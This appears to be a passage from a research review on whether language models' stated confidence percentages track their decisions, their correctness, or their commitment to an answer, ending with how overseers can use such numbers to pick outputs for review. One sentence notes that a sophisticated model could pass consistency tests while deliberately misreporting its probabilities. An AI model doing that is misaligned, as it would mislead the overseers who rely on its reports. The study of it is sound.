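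Barkan and colleagues found that every model was overconfident but made decisions that were approximately rational given its own estimates. Unlike Pal and colleagues, they asked for the estimate and the decision in the same conversation, which probably made the two more consistent.

Barkan and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model, so their standard for rationality allows for risk aversion. After several contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of those offered, which was close to ideal, but its average estimate of success fell much less and stayed above 50%. They interpret this as strong risk aversion, but the model's choices may instead have taken account of its past failures better than its stated percentages did. A high threshold for accepting contracts and an inflated percentage would produce the same decisions, so we can't tell them apart without knowing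 one or the other.

### Penalties that hardly changed the answers

If a model's choices depend on a credence, they should change when the payoffs do. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this using RiskEval. Models earned one point for a right answer, lost $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and got nothing if they abstained. The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, which moves the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%.

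Ten models answered questions from three tests: school mathematics, graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very difficult expert questions. They also stated their confidence in each answer. On HLE in particular, they should have abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but their abstention rate hardly changed.

At 80% confidence, answering scores an average of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$ points if a wrong answer loses 10 points, and −19.2 if it loses 100. Abstaining scores 0. At penalties of 10 or more on HLE, the share of decisions that matched the model's own stated confidence ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain made a negligible difference.

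The stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either. A credence should stay the same, because a larger penalty is not evidence about whether the answer is right. If the number measured how strongly the model was willing to endorse an answer, we might expect it to fall as the penalty grew. But the number would also stay the same if the model wrote 90% out of habit.

The models would have scored higher if they had acted on their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues calculated what each model would have scored if a simple program had compared its stated confidence with the threshold to decide whether to answer. They divided the scores by $1+\lambda$ to make them comparable across penalties. At the high penalties on HLE, GPT-5-nano's average score would have risen from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten models would have improved, but none would have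 reached zero, the score for always abstaining, because their confidence was too high for their accuracy.

The prompt may have encouraged the models to answer, because it mentioned abstention in the scoring rule but followed this with an instruction to "provide your best answer" and state a confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows how much the wording can matter. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models from three stages of training. Abstaining earned $t$ points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so a model should answer when its probability of being right is above $t$.

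With $t$ at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with this line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were mostly responding to the format rather than being careful.

Moon then showed each model its own answer and stated the chance that it was correct, so the model had nothing to estimate and only had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. If that chance is 70%, a model following the rule gives the answer when the threshold $t$ is 0.5 and abstains when $t$ is 0.9. The average score was 0.037, where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. It rose to 0.182 when the prompt posed the same choice without any question or answer.

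These models therefore failed to apply the rule even when they were given the probability. An abstention rate that stays flat as the threshold rises is weak evidence that a model has no credence, because the model may have one and fail only to apply the rule to it. Larger models can be better at applying the rule without doing better overall. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 when Moon supplied the probability, but raising the threshold increased its abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 points.

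Some models respond to the stakes. Moon reports that the frontier models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but less often than would have maximised their score. The prompt listed refusal as one of two options, with its own letter. The models chose better when the experimenters split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's decisions depended on both its confidence and the threshold it was given, but a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

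### Tests that don't assume what the model wants

All of these experiments compare a model's choices with those of someone who wants to maximise points or money. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether any set of preferences could make the model's decisions fit its stated probabilities, if it roughly follows those preferences and sometimes makes mistakes. The preferences can depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on other details of the case, since otherwise they could explain any behaviour.

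This leaves two requirements, sufficiency and monotonicity. Sufficiency requires the stated probability to contain everything the model's decision reveals about the truth. For example, a model might state a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients. If the ones it diagnoses as ill are ill more often than the ones it clears, its decisions used information that is missing from the stated probability. Monotonicity requires the model to shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises.

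Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The model stated a probability in one conversation, and in another it either diagnosed the patient as ill or not ill, or deferred. They ran the 200 cases for each problem five times.

All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the sufficiency test, though often not by much. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error on average by 15.2% for Llama and by 4.9% to 6.2% for the other three models. Among the problems, heart disease had the largest average reduction, at 16.3%.

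Rounding should cause some failures. A model with credences of 28% and 32% in two cases might write 30% for both but act only on the second, so its decisions would reflect a difference that its stated percentages don't show. Recalibrating the probabilities did not remove the failures, which makes sense because changing every 30% to the same new number doesn't restore that difference.

The models did better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly satisfied it, six were consistent with a weaker version, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it. So for the strongest models, the stated probability was an incomplete but fairly good summary of what their decisions relied on.

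Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its probabilities. Doing well on the tests also did not guarantee that a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. When they compared a model's direct probability with the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, which should be equal under the law of total probability, no model was consistently best.

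Neither test can tell a probability from an endorsement score, because rescaling the percentages without changing their order leaves both results the same. The tests have this limitation because they don't assume anything about the model's preferences. Unless we know how much weight the model gives to a missed diagnosis, we can't say at what percentage it should start diagnosing.

### Sixteen answers from one hidden number

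In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder make the payoffs explicit and ask about each case in many ways. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a real patient's profile from a US health survey and decides whether to screen for chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** The model reads the transcript of a party game in which some players secretly belong to a hostile team, and decides whether to vote a particular player out.
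- **Social science.** The model reads the materials of a survey experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

They collected 16 outputs for every case: one numerical probability, two choices among five options (such as "somewhat likely"), and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One decision was made without guidance about when to act. The other 12 used four thresholds, each in three framings. For the 20% threshold, the first framing was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In the second, a missed case was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening. The third was a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. By the formula at the start of this section, someone who cares only about average harm and points should make the same choice in all three.

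Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 outputs. The chance that the model acts in response to prompt $j$ is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $\beta_j$ is positive and measures how sharply the choice depends on $z$. The model is as likely to act as not when the right-hand side is zero, and the value of $z$ at that point is its fitted threshold. With $\alpha_j = 2.77$ and $\beta_j = 2$, for example, the threshold is 20%. The model would act about 75% of the time when $z$ is 30% and about 17% of the time when $z$ is 10%.

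They estimated these settings on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from some of the outputs and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions, so one number seems to be enough for these decisions.

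Smolin and Wilder also tested the predictions in new settings. They fitted the relation between $z$ and the model's choices in two domains and two framings, then used it to predict choices in a third domain and framing. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for weaker ones. A habit specific to one setting, such as always accepting bets about patients, would not carry over to a new one.

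The most practical result for users is that, in the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the hidden number inferred from all the other outputs. Predictive power here means how much better than guessing a number orders pairs of cases. Guessing orders 50% of pairs correctly, so if the hidden number ordered 90% correctly and the stated probability ordered 88%, the stated probability would have 38/40, or 95%, of the predictive power.

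The models' decisions also added little information about the truth once Smolin and Wilder accounted for $z$. For the highly capable models, the average relative violation of sufficiency was below 5%.

This is good evidence that the percentage a strong model writes is connected to its decisions. But the percentage could still be an endorsement score, since the 90% figure depends only on the order of the cases. The rest of the fit is nearly as insensitive to the scale, because $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ can compensate for most of a shift or stretch in it.

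### Where the thresholds fall

The scale matters when we compare the fitted thresholds with the ones in the prompts. Suppose a model decides by its real credence but states a rescaled version of it when asked for a percentage. It will start to act when its credence reaches the threshold in the prompt, and the table shows the percentage it would state at that point.

| Instructed threshold | Bet against 1 point | Number is a probability | Squared | Exaggerated by $g$ | Neutral point at 50 |
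|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 | 33.3% | 11.1% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | Win 4 | 20% | 4% | 5.9% | 33.3% |
| 10% | Win 9 | 10% | 1% | 1.2% | 18.2% |
| 5% | Win 19 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.3% | 9.5% |

A two-sided agreement scale usually gives the same numbers as a probability when the question is yes or no, but in Werewolf the two differ. In the sample game that Smolin and Wilder print, a player knows that two of the other six survivors are werewolves, so without further clues each has a 1/3 chance of being one. Someone who used 50% to mean "no reason to suspect this player more than the others" would write 50%, which doubles the odds from 1:2 to 1:1. The last column applies the same doubling throughout.

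Smolin and Wilder show fitted thresholds for three models. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, had thresholds close to the instructed ones and similar in all three framings, which counts against the other three scales. Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds depended on the framing. Weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another framing. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this.

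They conclude that even the weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, but not necessarily on the scale of probabilities. These models' choices change with the hidden number in a sensible way, but they don't switch at the threshold given in the instructions. A user could still rely on such a model to judge which of two patients is more likely to be ill, but should not compare its 25% with a 20% threshold.

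One reason not to make too much of the good result for GPT-5.6 Terra is that Smolin and Wilder set the scale of $z$ by assuming that a model's stated probability equals $z$ on average. The thresholds therefore compare the model's choices with its own percentages rather than with an independent measure of its credence. When the two disagree, the comparison can't show which is at fault. The percentages can also be inaccurate even when they match the choices. If GPT-5.6 Terra overestimated every risk and acted on its overestimates, its thresholds would still be in the right place.

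The other reason is that the prompts ask the model to reason before it chooses. It could write down an estimate, work out that a bet winning four points is worth taking above 20%, and compare the two numbers. The thresholds would then fall in the right place even if the estimate began as a strength-of-endorsement score. But using a number to decide whether to take a bet is a large part of treating it as a probability.

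 The threshold test also leaves out whether the numbers fit one another, which is what the guaranteed-profit bets of Andrews and Sarkar measure.

### One model, many conversations

So far, this report has used "the model's credence" to mean one number per model and question. But a model that reasons before it answers will reason differently each time, and may reach different conclusions from the same facts. The credence could then belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole.

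Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, on 30 cases from each domain. For every case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which gave 25 probabilities per case.

About half of the variance in the answers to a given case came from differences between groups of answers that shared the same reasoning. For instance, if a model's percentages for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 points overall, the standard deviation within a group would typically be about 7 points. The reasoning therefore changes the percentage the model states, and the rest of the variation arises after the reasoning is complete.

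The decisions varied with the reasoning too. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 outputs after each one. Probabilities and decisions predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning. Outputs from different reasoning about the same case usually still had some predictive value. A model therefore seems to start each conversation with similar beliefs from its training, which then diverge across conversations as it reasons.

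This could explain some of the earlier mismatches. Pal et al. and Yamin et al. took the probability from one conversation and the decision from another. If the model reached 45% in the first and 55% in the second, its bet might contradict the first number but agree with the second. Such differences are most likely to reverse a bet when the stated probability is close to the market price. They are a less plausible explanation for the mismatches in RiskEval, where the models stated their confidence in the same reply as the answer they should have withheld.

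Asking for the percentage and the decision in the same conversation removes the variation between conversations, but it lets the model make its decision match the percentage it already gave. Both problems can be avoided by having the model reason once, then asking for the percentage and the decision in separate continuations of that reasoning, so that the percentage isn't in the context when the model decides.

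## What the number tracks besides the chance of being right

If a stated percentage is an endorsement score, it should track something other than the chance that the answer is right. Experiments point to three candidates: commitment, plausibility and agreement. Suppose a model has answered "Chicago" to the question about the 1904 Olympics. Commitment is the model's readiness to stand behind that answer, for example by giving it to a user instead of saying "I don't know". Plausibility is how well the answer fits the question, so "Chicago" would score high and "seven" would score low. Agreement is how far the model accepts a statement as true, not how well its samples agree with each other. This sounds like a credence, but it can also affect numbers that are supposed to measure something else, such as how certain another person is.

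All three usually rise and fall with credence, since a model with a high credence that Chicago hosted the Games should also be ready to assert it. To separate them, an experimenter needs cases where they don't rise and fall together.

### The decision to commit or abstain

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, collected a model's confidence rating and its decision to answer or abstain in separate calls. The model first answered a multiple-choice question. In a second call, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, either by choosing one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or by writing a whole number from 0 to 100. The request for a rating didn't mention abstention. In a third call, the model chose between giving the answer to a user and abstaining. It saw the question and answer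 but not the rating, so it couldn't match its decision to the rating.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B each answered 2,000 factual questions with four options and 500 science and mathematics questions with ten, all without reasoning. This gave eight combinations of model and question set. Kumaran also recorded the probability each model gave to the token for its chosen option, and calibrated that probability on other questions.

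The main measure is the decision–truth gap, which is a score's AUROC for predicting abstention minus its AUROC for predicting correctness on the same questions. If a score separates kept answers from withheld ones with an AUROC of 0.75, and right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60, the gap is +0.15.

| Score | AUROC for correctness | Range of gaps | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, labelled scale | 0.53–0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
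| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62–0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence was better at ranking answers by whether the model would keep them than by whether they were right. These results concern only the order of the answers, not the scale of the number. The median for the 0–100 scale excludes one combination, in which Gemma 4 wrote 100 more than 98% of the time.

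The gap doesn't depend on one prompt or one kind of model. The standard prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%, but the gap in stated confidence was still positive in nearly every combination. Four reasoning models, tested on the labelled scale with four question sets, had a median gap of +0.16, and the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

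### Could a threshold on a belief explain the gap?

A calibrated credence can produce a gap like this. Suppose a model gives ten answers at each of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and exactly 9, 7, 5 and 3 of them are right. It abstains whenever its credence is below 60%. The percentages then predict abstention with an AUROC of 1, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.76, because some of the answers at 90% are wrong and some of those at 30% are right. The gap of +0.24 is larger than any of the medians in the table.

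Kumaran therefore considers a rival account, in which stated confidence is a noisy reading of a single truth signal and the model abstains when that reading is too low. To test this, Kumaran fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from the calibrated token probability, then subtracted the prediction from each answer's stated confidence. For example, if the line predicts a stated confidence of 75% for answers with a token probability of 60%, an answer rated 85% has a remainder of +10 points and one rated 65% has a remainder of −10. If the remainder is only noise in the report, it should predict neither abstention nor correctness.

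For the labelled scale, the part of stated confidence left after removing the token probability predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing (median AUROC 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from the token probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Controlling for question difficulty on the factual questions made hardly any difference, so difficulty does not explain the result.

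This is good evidence that stated confidence has a component that is connected to the decision but unrelated to correctness. It is weaker evidence that this component is commitment. Suppose the model is too sure of some answers and too doubtful of others. These errors of belief would affect both the number it states and its decision to commit, and they could easily be unrelated to whether the answer is right. The remainder would then predict abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. Kumaran's preferred account adds a second component to the truth signal, but we can't tell from the analysis whether this component is a readiness to commit or an error of belief. Kumaran also grants that a subjective estimate can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence.

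Kumaran gives some weight to the combinations where the remainder did worse than chance at predicting correctness, because extra evidence about the truth could not do that. However, the subtraction alone could produce this result. If a model states 95% for nearly every answer, the remainder among those answers varies only with the token probability, and it is lowest where the token probability is highest. Those answers are also the most likely to be right, so a low remainder would go with correct answers.

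The test also needs a good proxy for the truth signal. Token probability is good enough in models that answer immediately. In the reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them, so subtracting token probability leaves some of the truth signal in the stated number. The reasoning models therefore show the gap clearly but are less useful for explaining it. None of the eight models is among the strongest now available. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra changed its decisions at close to the instructed percentages, which would not be expected if the number measured only commitment.

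### Evidence from inside Gemma 4

Kumaran also probed Gemma 4's activations immediately after its answer, before any text about committing or abstaining. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears once there is an answer to assess.

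We should expect some difference between the two probes even if the model has an ordinary credence, because the model's decision depends on its own state and the correctness of its answer depends on the world. Kumaran found that the activations fell into two clusters along the direction used to predict the decision, and the smaller cluster held 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% abstention rate. This clustering looks more like a decision already made than a graded belief, but a probe trained to separate two groups tends to exaggerate the distance between them.

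The steering experiment tests whether the connection is causal. Kumaran subtracted Gemma 4's average activations on 100 low-confidence answers from those on 100 high-confidence ones to get a direction associated with stated confidence. Kumaran then removed the part that this direction shared with a similar one for token probability, and added or subtracted the rest while the model was deciding whether to commit to an answer. On 200 other questions, Gemma 4 abstained more often when pushed towards low confidence and less often when pushed towards high confidence. The second effect was smaller, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Kumaran did not run this test on Gemma 3 because its two directions were so similar that the remainder would have been hard to interpret.

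The experiment makes it unlikely that stated confidence merely correlates with the decision, because something specific to stated confidence can change what the model does. But a credence is also supposed to guide choices, so the result doesn't favour commitment over a mistaken belief. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer, as in RiskEval, could distinguish between the two, but only in a model whose decisions respond to the penalty.

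Another way to separate endorsement from the chance of being right is to change whose answer it appears to be. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented answers either as the model's own or as part of the user's message. Under all three methods of measuring confidence, the model was more confident in answers presented as its own. Sycophancy would instead make it more confident in the user's answers.

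The models were more confident in answers presented as their own. They were also significantly worse calibrated on those answers, so the extra confidence was not justified, even though a model might have good reason to be more confident in its own answers than in a stranger's. This result most clearly supports the view that the stated percentage also tracks commitment to an answer, because the question and the answer stay the same and only the answer's presented author changes.

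### Right answers, plausible answers and mismatched ones

The evidence that the number tracks plausibility comes from changing the answer. Kim and Kang, whose measurements of token probability appeared at the start, tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They wrote an answer after the word "Guess:" and let the model fill in only the probability, without telling it who had written the answer. Giving a model its own answer back changed its stated confidence by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the procedure itself has little effect.

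The correct answer received only 5.6 points more than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The correct answer got the lower number in 22% of pairs, and the two were equal in 46%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer got the higher number in about 55% of pairs, which is barely better than guessing. But when Kim and Kang supplied the correct answer to a different question, such as a person's name where the question asked for a date, the average was only 18.3%.

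The number therefore seems to depend on whether an answer fits the question, and much less on whether a fitting answer is true. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because Kim and Kang used the mismatched answers only for questions that no other model had got wrong, and these were presumably easier.

A small difference between right and plausible wrong answers is also compatible with a credence, because a model that can't tell whether St. Louis or Chicago hosted the Games should give them similar numbers. The effect of wording is harder to reconcile with a credence. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the standard form of the correct answer received 11.4 points more than an alternative form, about twice the difference between right and plausible wrong answers. Both forms name the same thing, so a model that recognises both should give them the same credence. The standard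 form matched what the models wrote in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative, so familiar wording may have raised the number.

When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own answer 4.4 points more than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one. The prompt did not say which answer was its own, so Kim and Kang suggest that the model may be agreeing with what it already believes. These results suggest that the number tracks plausibility and, to some extent, agreement. They don't show whether it tracks commitment, because the models never had to decide whether to give an answer. They also come from small models and short answers, so a larger model that knows more might distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better.

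### When the model forms its rating

If the percentage reports a state of the model, that state has to exist before the model writes the number. Kumaran and colleagues compared two possibilities in Gemma 3 27B. The model could work out a rating from the question and answer only when prompted for one, or it could assess the answer as it finishes reading or writing it, store the result, and retrieve it later.

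The important position is the line break just after the answer. Activations at any position can depend only on the text before it, so nothing at the line break can depend on a request for a rating that comes later. Kumaran and colleagues tested what the model stores there in several ways:

- **Steering.** Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence direction at the line break raised or lowered the later rating. Doing the same one token further on had no effect.
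- **Restoring.** When they replaced the activations of the answer with averages, the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring only the activations at the line break partly brought it back.
- **Swapping.** They copied the activations at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed.
- **Blocking.** They stopped the position that produces the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

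These results suggest that the model stores an assessment of its answer. Similar experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and on Magistral Small, a reasoning model, also pointed to the position just after the answer as the place where the assessment is stored. At least in these models, then, a stated percentage reflects more than a habit of writing certain numerals when asked for confidence.

Stated confidence also reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering at the position that produces the answer's first token did not change the stated confidence.

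Kumaran and colleagues interpret the stored state as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which would support the view that the number tracks plausibility. But their experiments mainly show where the state is and that it affects the rating. They don't establish whether it represents fit, truth or readiness to commit. The later commitment study interpreted activations at the equivalent position in Gemma 4 as readiness to commit.

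*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that steering an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B changed its abstention rate from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between the answers and the option to abstain, and about a quarter from changing how the model turned confidence into a decision.

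The steering result is limited evidence about the stated percentage because the steering direction came from token probabilities, specifically from how far the model preferred its best answer to abstaining. Steering along that direction was almost certain to affect abstention. A more relevant finding is that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits the view that the percentage tracks commitment, but a mistaken belief would also explain it.

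### What pushes the number up

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of a model that produce high ratings for wrong answers. For questions that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly, the researchers replaced the wrong answer with the correct one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. They then measured how much more likely the model was to write high numbers, such as 85 and 90, than low ones, such as 10 and 20.

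The correct answer sometimes increased this preference, as it should. The researchers concentrated on cases where the correct answer sharply reduced the preference, so that the model rated its own mistake above the truth. Both answers appeared in the conversation as the model's own, so the ownership effect can't explain the drop. The model must have responded to the content of the answers, which fits agreement or plausibility better than commitment.

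The preference for high numbers in these cases depended on a small part of the network, mostly in its middle and later layers. Removing fewer than 0.6% of the possible connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference. Largely the same components mattered across three sets of questions, so the cause does not seem specific to one subject.

Steering the ten most important components during the rating reduced Qwen's calibration error on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111. Because the models were overconfident, a general push towards lower numbers could account for much of this drop, and such a push would not make the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Still, the study shows that part of the rating comes from a mechanism that inflates it, and that changing the mechanism changes the rating. The rating could still be an exaggerated report of a credence.

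### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, asking each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right. They trained one probe to predict this rate from the model's activations and another to predict the model's stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, before any training as a chat assistant, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy.

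Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer. Moving the activations along a direction for stated confidence changed the stated percentage a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average on mathematics problems was 45% without this steering, and steering could lower it to 18% or raise it to 86%.

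If the percentage reflected only the model's information about its accuracy, we would expect the two directions to be more closely aligned. But nearly perpendicular probes are weaker evidence of independence than they may seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost perpendicular. Probes with nearly perpendicular weights can also give correlated outputs, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The same caution applies to Kumaran's probes for correctness and commitment, whose cosine was −0.01.

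Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence ones, did the same for low and high accuracy, and measured the cosine similarity between the two differences. When Qwen only had to say how confident it was of answering a question correctly, the similarity reached +0.26, so the two differences pointed in somewhat similar directions. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply, the similarity went as low as −0.63, so the change from low to high confidence was closer to the change from high to low accuracy.

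Miao and Ungar take this to mean that the model has the information but fails to put it into words. The stated number would then be a poor report of better information inside the model, as Cacioli found in the smaller Gemma 3 4B. But Miao and Ungar's experiments don't show what the number reflects instead. It could be commitment, plausibility or agreement, or just a habit of writing high numbers.

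### What someone else means by "likely"

Probability words such as "likely" give the clearest evidence that the number also tracks the model's agreement with a claim, because an experimenter can ask about a person whose opinion differs from the model's. Suppose Maria believes it is likely that Quito is the capital of Peru. If a model is asked what probability Maria has in mind, its answer should depend on what she means by "likely" and hardly at all on the fact that the capital is Lima.

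Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, put questions of this kind to ten models and to people. They paired 14 expressions, such as "almost certain" and "unlikely", with statements that were either impossible to check, such as that Maria's boss has two pets, or well-known truths or falsehoods. On the uncheckable statements, seven of the ten models matched the typical human interpretation of the expressions better than an individual person did on average.

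The models' own assessments of a statement affected the numbers they gave. Among the six models that matched people best, the average was 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, although the speakers used the same words about both. For the word "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People showed the same tendency, but much more weakly. In a second test with 400 other statements, nine of the ten models gave significantly different numbers for true and false statements, with differences of about 6 to 17 points.

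A small difference could be reasonable. Most people know that Lima is the capital of Peru, so a speaker who calls this "possible" may be understating their certainty. But people can make the same inference, and their answers differed much less. The models seem to have mixed their own opinion of the statement into a number that was supposed to describe the speaker's. This is evidence that the number tracks agreement rather than commitment, since the models had given no answer of their own to commit to. The result shows that the wording of a request does not fully determine what the number measures. It doesn't show that the models lacked a credence, because the opinion they mixed in could have been one.

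*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* covers 11 probability words and 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are newer than the models Belem and colleagues tested. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was again for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People also disagree with each other about this word, and tend to place it near either 0% or 50%.

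The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked what number that word stood for. Most models returned a number close to the original, while a few did no better than chance. The better models therefore translate between words and numbers fairly consistently. But the prompts contained no speaker and no statement, so we don't know from this study whether GPT-5.5 would still give a higher number to Maria's "likely" when it agrees with her.

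## What an overseer can do with a stated percentage

A percentage that partly tracks commitment or plausibility can still be useful for some purposes. An overseer is a person or organisation responsible for checking a model's work, such as an accounting firm that lets a model process invoices and has staff review some of the results. The firm needs to know whether acting on a stated 96% is better than ignoring it, but it doesn't have to settle whether the number is a probability or a strength-of-endorsement score.

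### What each use requires

Ranking is the least demanding use of a stated percentage. If staff have time to review 50 of today's 1,000 invoices, they can take the 50 with the lowest percentages, and they would pick the same 50 if the percentages were rescaled in a way that preserved their order. An endorsement score is therefore good enough if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones.

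To use a fixed cut-off, such as "review everything below 95%", the firm also has to know how often the answers on each side of it are wrong, so the percentages must be calibrated near 95% for the kind of invoice being checked.

An overseer who weighs the cost of a review against the cost of a mistake needs percentages that are calibrated over the whole scale, because the right cut-off depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a review costs a firm $1. The model is 60% sure that it put a receipt in the right category, where a mistake would cost $2, and 99% sure that it has the right account number for a payment, where a mistake would cost $200. Skipping the review loses 0.4 × $2 = $0.80 on average for the receipt and 0.01 × $200 = $2 for the payment. The firm should therefore review only the payment, even though the model is much surer of it. The cut-off for this payment is 99.5%,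 which a model can't express if it writes only whole numbers.

Combining several percentages into one requires them to be coherent as well.

| Use | What the percentages need | Would an endorsement score do? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which cases to review first | The right order | Yes |
| Applying a fixed cut-off | Calibration near the cut-off | Only after a conversion based on known outcomes |
| Weighing different costs | Calibration over the whole scale | Only after converting the whole scale |
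| Combining several numbers | Calibration and coherence | Not in general |

A firm might also want to predict whether a model will stand by an answer. Kumaran's results suggest that the stated percentage can predict this better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

### A review that costs 1 and a mistake that costs 20

Suppose a review costs 1 dollar and always catches a mistake, and a missed mistake costs 20 dollars. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1/20, or 5%. If the model states 96%, the chance of a mistake appears to be 4% and the expected loss from skipping the review is 80 cents, so the overseer skips it. But if answers marked 96% are wrong 30% of the time, the expected loss is 6 dollars, which is more than the review would have cost.

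The table applies the rule to an invented batch of 1,000 answers.

| Stated | Answers | Wrong | Cost of skipping review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 15 (3%) | 300 | 500 |
| 96% | 300 | 90 (30%) | 1,800 | 300 |
| 90% | 200 | 80 (40%) | 1,600 | 200 |

Under the rule, the overseer reviews only the answers marked 90%, for a total cost of 2,300. An overseer who trusted the percentages would have expected a cost of 540. Reviewing every answer would have cost 1,000. The percentages still put the three groups in the right order. If the overseer replaces each percentage with the group's measured error rate, the rule is to review the two groups with the lowest percentages, and the total cost falls to 800.

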